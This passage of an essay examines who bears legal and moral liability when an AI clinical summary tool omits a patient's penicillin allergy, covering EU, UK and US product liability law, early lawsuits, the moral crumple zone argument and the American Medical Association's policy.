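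The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that responsibility for omissions will now fall more heavily on clinicians and trusts. Previously, a supplier had to register its scribe as a Class I device, the lowest-risk category, to join the NHS's supplier list. The college has a point, but the old rule offered less protection than it may seem, because only higher-risk classes need outside certification. The loss of device manufacturers' legal duty to report serious incidents probably matters more. England's health safety investigator has opened an investigation into these tools, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

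Developers can be sued over a product even if it isn't regulated as a medical device. In the US, they may even be more exposed to lawsuits without that regulation, because federal law blocks many state injury claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest form of approval.

### Suing the developer in the United States

Reid has no contract with the developer, and American courts disagree about whether software counts as a product under product liability law. If it doesn't, she has to prove that the developer was careless. Her best evidence would be that the developer chose the 30-note limit and didn't display it. The company that supplied the underlying language model has a good defence, because the model never received the 2006 note.

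The developer will cite its contract with the hospital, which probably leaves medical decisions to doctors. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death, involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left the final decisions to doctors. Rulings like this leave doctors exposed to liability, and the American Medical Association has asked lawmakers to protect them. But the software in the Alabama case was not an LLM, and courts in other states may decide differently.

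The argument that a professional was supposed to check is fairly strong in Reid's case, because one question would have revealed the allergy. It would be much weaker if the tool had left out a radiologist's old suspicion of cancer that the patient was never told about, because neither asking her nor reading the summary carefully would have revealed it. A developer that advertises how much reading its tool saves will also struggle to argue that it expected doctors to read everything.

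### The EU's new rules on defective products

Reid would have a stronger claim against the developer under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless, and explicitly counts software as a product.

The directive applies to products that companies first market or put into service from December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still governed every tool in use at the start of that month. The new directive's original text covered products marketed after December 9 and left those marketed before that date under the old rules, so neither directive covered a product launched that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

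A tool that entered the EU market in 2025 therefore stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2027. Replacing its language model might change the tool enough to bring it under the new rules, but courts would have to decide that. EU countries had until December 9 to pass their own versions of the law. If a country is late, Reid probably couldn't use the directive itself against a private company.

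Reid would still have to prove that the tool was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the developer presented the tool and what uses the developer could reasonably foresee. The developer would reply that it designed the tool for professionals who check its output. Reid could answer that a fluent summary looks complete and that doctors predictably skip the notes. Her argument seems stronger, but it would be much weaker if the summary had begun "Based on 30 of 400 notes. Allergies not checked."

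If the tool is defective, the directive leaves the developer fewer defences than it had in Alabama:

| Developer's defence | Effect under the directive |
|---|---|
| The contract leaves decisions to doctors | It can't limit what the developer owes Reid |
| The doctor should have asked about allergies | The doctor's failure doesn't reduce what the developer owes Reid |
| Reid herself was at fault, for example by hiding the allergy | A court may reduce or refuse compensation |
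| Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | A valid defence in most countries, but a weak one here because the developer chose the limit |

The directive also makes it easier for Reid to prove her case. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the list of notes the tool received. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the tool was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. But the order covers only evidence the developer has, so a company that keeps no logs has little to disclose. Reid might then rely on another presumption, which applies when a claimant faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect but can show that one is likely.

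A developer could also argue that the summary is information rather than a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Reid would reply that her injury came from a fault in the software itself, in the way it selected her notes. No court seems to have decided this point for an AI summary.

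A hospital that builds its own tool may count as a manufacturer, because the directive's definition includes those who develop a product for their own use. A public hospital might avoid liability by arguing that it wasn't acting commercially.

The directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data. A company that lost money because a summary omitted the exceptions in a contract couldn't claim under it. The directive also doesn't apply in Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the old EU rules and it is still unclear whether software on its own is a product.

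### Lawsuits so far

Few malpractice claims over AI notes or summaries are publicly known, and no published ruling seems to establish who pays when a clinical summary leaves something out. NHS England calls liability for AI in the health service "largely uncharted".

The AI scribe lawsuits that have attracted attention are about privacy. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* reports that a patient in San Diego learned from his medical notes that a clinic had recorded his appointment, and sued because he hadn't consented. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026) describes similar claims against Sutter Health and Memorial Healthcare Services, and neither lawsuit depends on whether the notes were accurate.

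An injury claim against OpenAI is closer to Reid's case. According to CBS News' *USA* (2026), a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. His claim still differs considerably from Reid's because he consulted the chatbot directly, not through a doctor.

As with claims against lawyers, the shortage of cases is weak evidence that summaries rarely hurt anyone. The tools are new, and malpractice claims take years. According to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, a claim over an AI note also requires a narrow chain of events: the physician misses a significant error, the documentation falls below the standard of care, and the patient is harmed as a result. With a chart summary, the patient also has to find out that it existed. The man in Florida knew that he had used ChatGPT, but Reid knows only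 that her doctor prescribed the wrong drug. She may never learn that the doctor had read a summary.

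## Whether the person who signs should bear the blame

Courts and regulators in both professions usually start from the rule that whoever signs a document or makes a decision is responsible for all of it, including the parts that software wrote. Critics find this unfair when the error is an omission the signer could not realistically have noticed. Some of the disagreement comes from treating blame and compensation as one question, even though a hospital can compensate a patient when nobody behaved badly. A doctor can also deserve blame for a mistake that hurt nobody.

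### The case for the signer's full responsibility

If one named person answers for a decision, the patient or client knows whom to ask. When many people contribute, each can blame someone else, a difficulty that the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Elden's accountants did this when they blamed an editor for their false summaries. If a chart summary is faulty, the hospital could blame the software developer, and the developer could blame the company that supplied the language model.

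The signer is also often the only person with both the training to recognise a serious mistake and the authority to correct it. An engineer at the software company doesn't know that a patient's rash matters, and a hospital manager can't change the prescription.

Blaming the person who signs should also encourage care. The US Supreme Court relied on this reason in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), which concerned the rule that a lawyer must sign every court filing. It held that judges could fine only the lawyer who signed a groundless filing, not the lawyer's firm, because the rule was meant to make signers take personal responsibility. Since the rule was amended in 1993, judges have normally had to hold the firm jointly responsible.

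Some evidence suggests that people check more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) gave students a simulated flight task and a computer aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation-bias errors. But in an earlier experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling professional pilots that they would have to justify their performance made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more, so extra pressure may add little for professionals. The pilots also had instruments that contradicted the computer, whereas a doctor reading a chart summary would have to search hundreds of notes to check it.

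The threat of a lawsuit may do less than a duty to explain the decision to make the person who signs read carefully. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied US military hospitals, where active-duty service members could not sue for malpractice but their families could. The results suggest that doctors spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to those patients. This is only indirect evidence about summaries, because the study measured treatment rather than how carefully doctors read charts.

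### The case against it

The opposing argument has four steps:

1. Someone deserves blame for missing an error only if they had a real chance to detect it.
2. People often miss errors in fluent drafts, and they may be unable to detect an omission without reading the source.
3. Employers set the workload and choose the tool.
4. The signer therefore takes the blame for failures that other people could have prevented more easily.

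The first step of the argument is convincing for blame but not for compensation. For example, the EU's new product liability rules can make a developer pay compensation even if it was careful.

The second step is strong for omissions but weaker for other errors. In the patient-message experiment, about two thirds of the physicians missed each planted error. It is hard to call a doctor careless for missing what most competent colleagues also miss. But a whole profession can be careless, and one of the planted errors was a misspelled drug name, which takes seconds to look up.

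The third step fits an employed doctor who has 20 visits a day and a summary that opens with every chart, but it applies much less well to a law partner who buys the software and decides how many cases to accept.

Sometimes two people could each have prevented the same harm, so the conclusion doesn't always follow. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should generally fall on whoever could have avoided them most cheaply. In Anna Reid's case, the developer could have displayed "30 of 400 notes" and the doctor could have asked one question about allergies, so both deserve blame.

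The argument is much stronger if the missing fact is a radiologist's old suspicion of cancer, which Reid couldn't have mentioned. Her doctor might have needed hours to find it, while the hospital could have included old radiology reports for every patient by changing a setting.

### The moral crumple zone

The best-known version of this argument is *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when the system fails, even if that person had little control over it, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

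One of her two main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a control-room light led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The other example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. In both cases, Elish argues, people focused on human error and paid too little attention to how the system had made it likely.

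A doctor who relies on a chart summary is in a similar position. The doctor reads the summary in place of most of the chart and has to correct it at the few points where it fails, though nothing signals where those are.

One objection is that the presidential commission on Three Mile Island criticised the operators' training, the control room and the regulator as well as the operators. Another is that two famous accidents can't show how often operators take too much of the blame.

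Operators are sometimes at fault as well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators had also criticised its supervision of drivers. The case supports Elish's description of who gets blamed, but the driver could have prevented the death by watching the road.

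Doctors and lawyers also have more power than most operators. They earn more, they can often refuse to use a tool, and the law reserves certain decisions for them partly because they accept responsibility. Elish's account seems to fit a junior caseworker at the Home Office better than a senior partner at a law firm.

### The same omission by a human assistant

Professionals relied on other people's summaries long before LLMs. Suppose Reid's doctor asks for a one-page summary of her chart, and the summary omits the penicillin reaction. A junior doctor, a records assistant who condenses charts much as a paralegal condenses depositions, or a model could have written it.

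| | Junior doctor | Records assistant | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can explain the omission | Yes, if she remembers | Yes, if he remembers | Its explanation may not match how it wrote the summary |
| Owes Reid a professional duty | Yes | Usually not, but the hospital answers for his work | No |
| Response to the mistake | Training, supervision or a complaint to the regulator | Training or dismissal | A new setting, prompt or model |
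| Who else makes the mistake | Perhaps nobody | Perhaps colleagues with the same training | Every hospital with the same version and settings |

Whoever wrote the summary, the doctor deserves the same blame for not asking about allergies.

Whether a junior colleague or a model wrote the summary matters more when the summary omits the radiologist's suspicion. Most people would let the doctor rely on a competent junior colleague and would blame the junior for the omission. A model can't take that share of the blame, but giving it to the doctor would mean that the doctor deserves more blame for exactly the same conduct.

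Doctors rely on laboratory machines that nobody can punish, because the laboratory tests the machines and knows how often they fail. This weakens the argument that a doctor should check a model's work more carefully than a junior doctor's because reliance on the junior is reasonable partly because she can lose her licence. If nobody has measured how often a summary tool omits important facts, the doctor has good reason to be cautious, but the hospital that installed it untested bears more of the blame.

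American courts once held surgeons responsible for the mistakes of almost everyone in the operating room. In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court compared a surgeon to the captain of a ship and held that an obstetrician could be liable for an intern's mistake with a newborn's eye drops. Many charitable hospitals were then immune from lawsuits, so a patient might otherwise have had nobody to sue. Most courts abandoned or narrowed the doctrine as hospitals lost that immunity and surgical teams became more specialised. Courts could similarly limit the liability of clinicians who sign AI summaries if patients gain a practical way to claim against hospitals and developers.

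The most important difference between a model and a human assistant is scale. If Epic's chart summaries omitted a dangerous allergy once in every 10,000 uses, there would be 1,600 omissions a month at 16 million monthly uses. A doctor with 400 visits a month would encounter one about every two years and might not notice it. No one doctor could see the pattern, but Epic or a large hospital could find it by testing a big enough sample, and one change to the software could prevent most of the omissions. That is a strong reason to hold the developer and hospital responsible for recurring errors, but it doesn't excuse a doctor who skips a question that would have caught the error.

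### The American Medical Association's policy

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, wants to move much of the liability away from doctors. Its November 2026 policy, as Bettelheim describes it, calls for:

- federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended
- liability for hospitals, insurers and technology vendors if a specific AI product that they require causes a harmful error
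- laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data

The second demand has a long history. Nashville Medical News describes an earlier AMA policy under which whoever mandates AI use "must be assigned all applicable liability".

In one of the AMA's examples, which closely resembles a faulty summary, an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to verify what information it used. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA also argued, in an October issue brief, that physicians shouldn't have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when so much is outside their control. This is essentially Elish's argument, although the brief also gives physicians responsibilities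 of their own.

Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the brief's framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can require a hospital or practice to cover the vendor's losses when a patient sues, in which case making the vendor liable achieves little.

Critics could object that doctors want authority over AI without the liability that goes with it. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies that AI should assist physicians and not make decisions autonomously. Margaret Lozovatsky, the AMA's chief medical information officer, has said that "clinical decision-making must still lie with clinicians". The AMA could reply that doctors should answer for their judgment but not for facts that never reached them. That distinction is reasonable, but it wouldn't protect Reid's doctor, because the failure to ask about allergies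 was a matter of judgment.

The phrase "as intended" is also a problem, because developers usually intend clinicians to check the output. If the instructions require a doctor to verify a summary against the chart, a doctor who reads only the summary hasn't used it as intended and would lose the law's protection. Developers could therefore remove that protection by adding this requirement to the user manual. But if "as intended" meant only reading the summary before a visit, the law could protect a doctor who skipped basic questions.

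"Required" is just as hard to define. A hospital could make the summaries optional but give doctors too little time to work without them. A fair rule would have to account for doctors' schedules as well as the written policy.

Patients have the most to lose if lawmakers adopt only part of the policy. Suppose a state protected Reid's doctor but let the developer escape liability through its contract, as in the Alabama heart-screening case. Reid might then be unable to recover damages from either. Compulsory insurance wouldn't solve this, because a liability insurer normally pays only when the company it insures is liable. Lawmakers would need to make the hospital or developer liable before they protect the doctor, or at the same time.

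The AMA told the federal government in 2025 that liability concerns make physicians hesitate to adopt AI. The AMA has its own interests here, but the hesitation also affects patients. It harms them if the tool would have helped, and protects them if the tool often omits allergies. Rejecting AI may also expose doctors to liability, however. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. That finding applies more directly to a diagnosis than to a summary, which usually gives the doctor nothing to disagree with.

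### Other ways to divide liability

Several other proposals would put the cost of Reid's injury on different people:

| Who would be liable | Closest support | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| The signer | Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE bill (2025) | Developers have less reason to prevent errors that signers can't see |
| The hospital or firm | A 1991 study for the American Law Institute | Employers may take more control over professional decisions |
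| The developer | The AMA, for many injuries; the EU's new directive, for defective products | The hospital may have caused the error by configuring the tool badly |
| The signer, but only for skipping a set procedure | The American Bar Association's Opinion 512, in part | A fixed procedure misses problems that its authors didn't foresee |

The Lummis bill is nearly the reverse of the AMA's policy. It would shield developers from many lawsuits over professionals' use of their tools, provided the developers published certain details about their models, and would leave doctors and lawyers responsible. If a legislature gave both developers and doctors the protection they want, Reid could sue only the hospital.

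Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring the tools' performance, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. The hospitals are right that they can't easily inspect a model, but they can see how many notes their summaries cover, and they know how long their doctors have to read them.

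Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis who studies algorithms in society, told Axios that "you can't just hold the end user responsible". He thinks US courts are increasingly holding the companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does. He may be right about the general direction, but the Alabama ruling shows that a developer can still escape liability for a medical tool.

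A practical advantage of making the hospital pay is that Reid wouldn't have to work out whether the doctor, the settings or the model caused her injury. Patients in England already have some of this advantage because they can sue the hospital trust.

Even if a hospital pays for an AI error, the doctor who signed could still face the regulator alone. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor in Leicester, was convicted of manslaughter in 2015 after a six-year-old boy died of sepsis. She had made serious mistakes, but she was also covering for absent colleagues on a day when a computer failure delayed blood results. She lost her place on the medical register in 2018 and regained it on appeal that year.

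Blaming the person who signs could be fairer if a checking procedure set out in advance what signers must do. For a chart summary, the doctor might have to ask about allergies, open the allergy list and check which notes the tool had read. For a contract, the lawyer might have to read the liability clauses and every definition they use. The employer would have to allow enough time for these checks, and a signer who completed them would have a defence.

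Maine offered a similar defence in the 1990s to doctors who followed certain clinical guidelines, but the doctors hardly ever used it. A bigger problem is that the defence protects the doctor even when the procedure fails to protect the patient. If a doctor completed every check and still missed the radiologist's suspicion, Reid would be just as ill. The defence therefore works best when the hospital remains liable for harm the checks fail to prevent. Splitting liability this way would do little for a lawyer who practises alone, because she is both the signer and the firm. Her clients would have to rely on her insurance or a claim against the developer.
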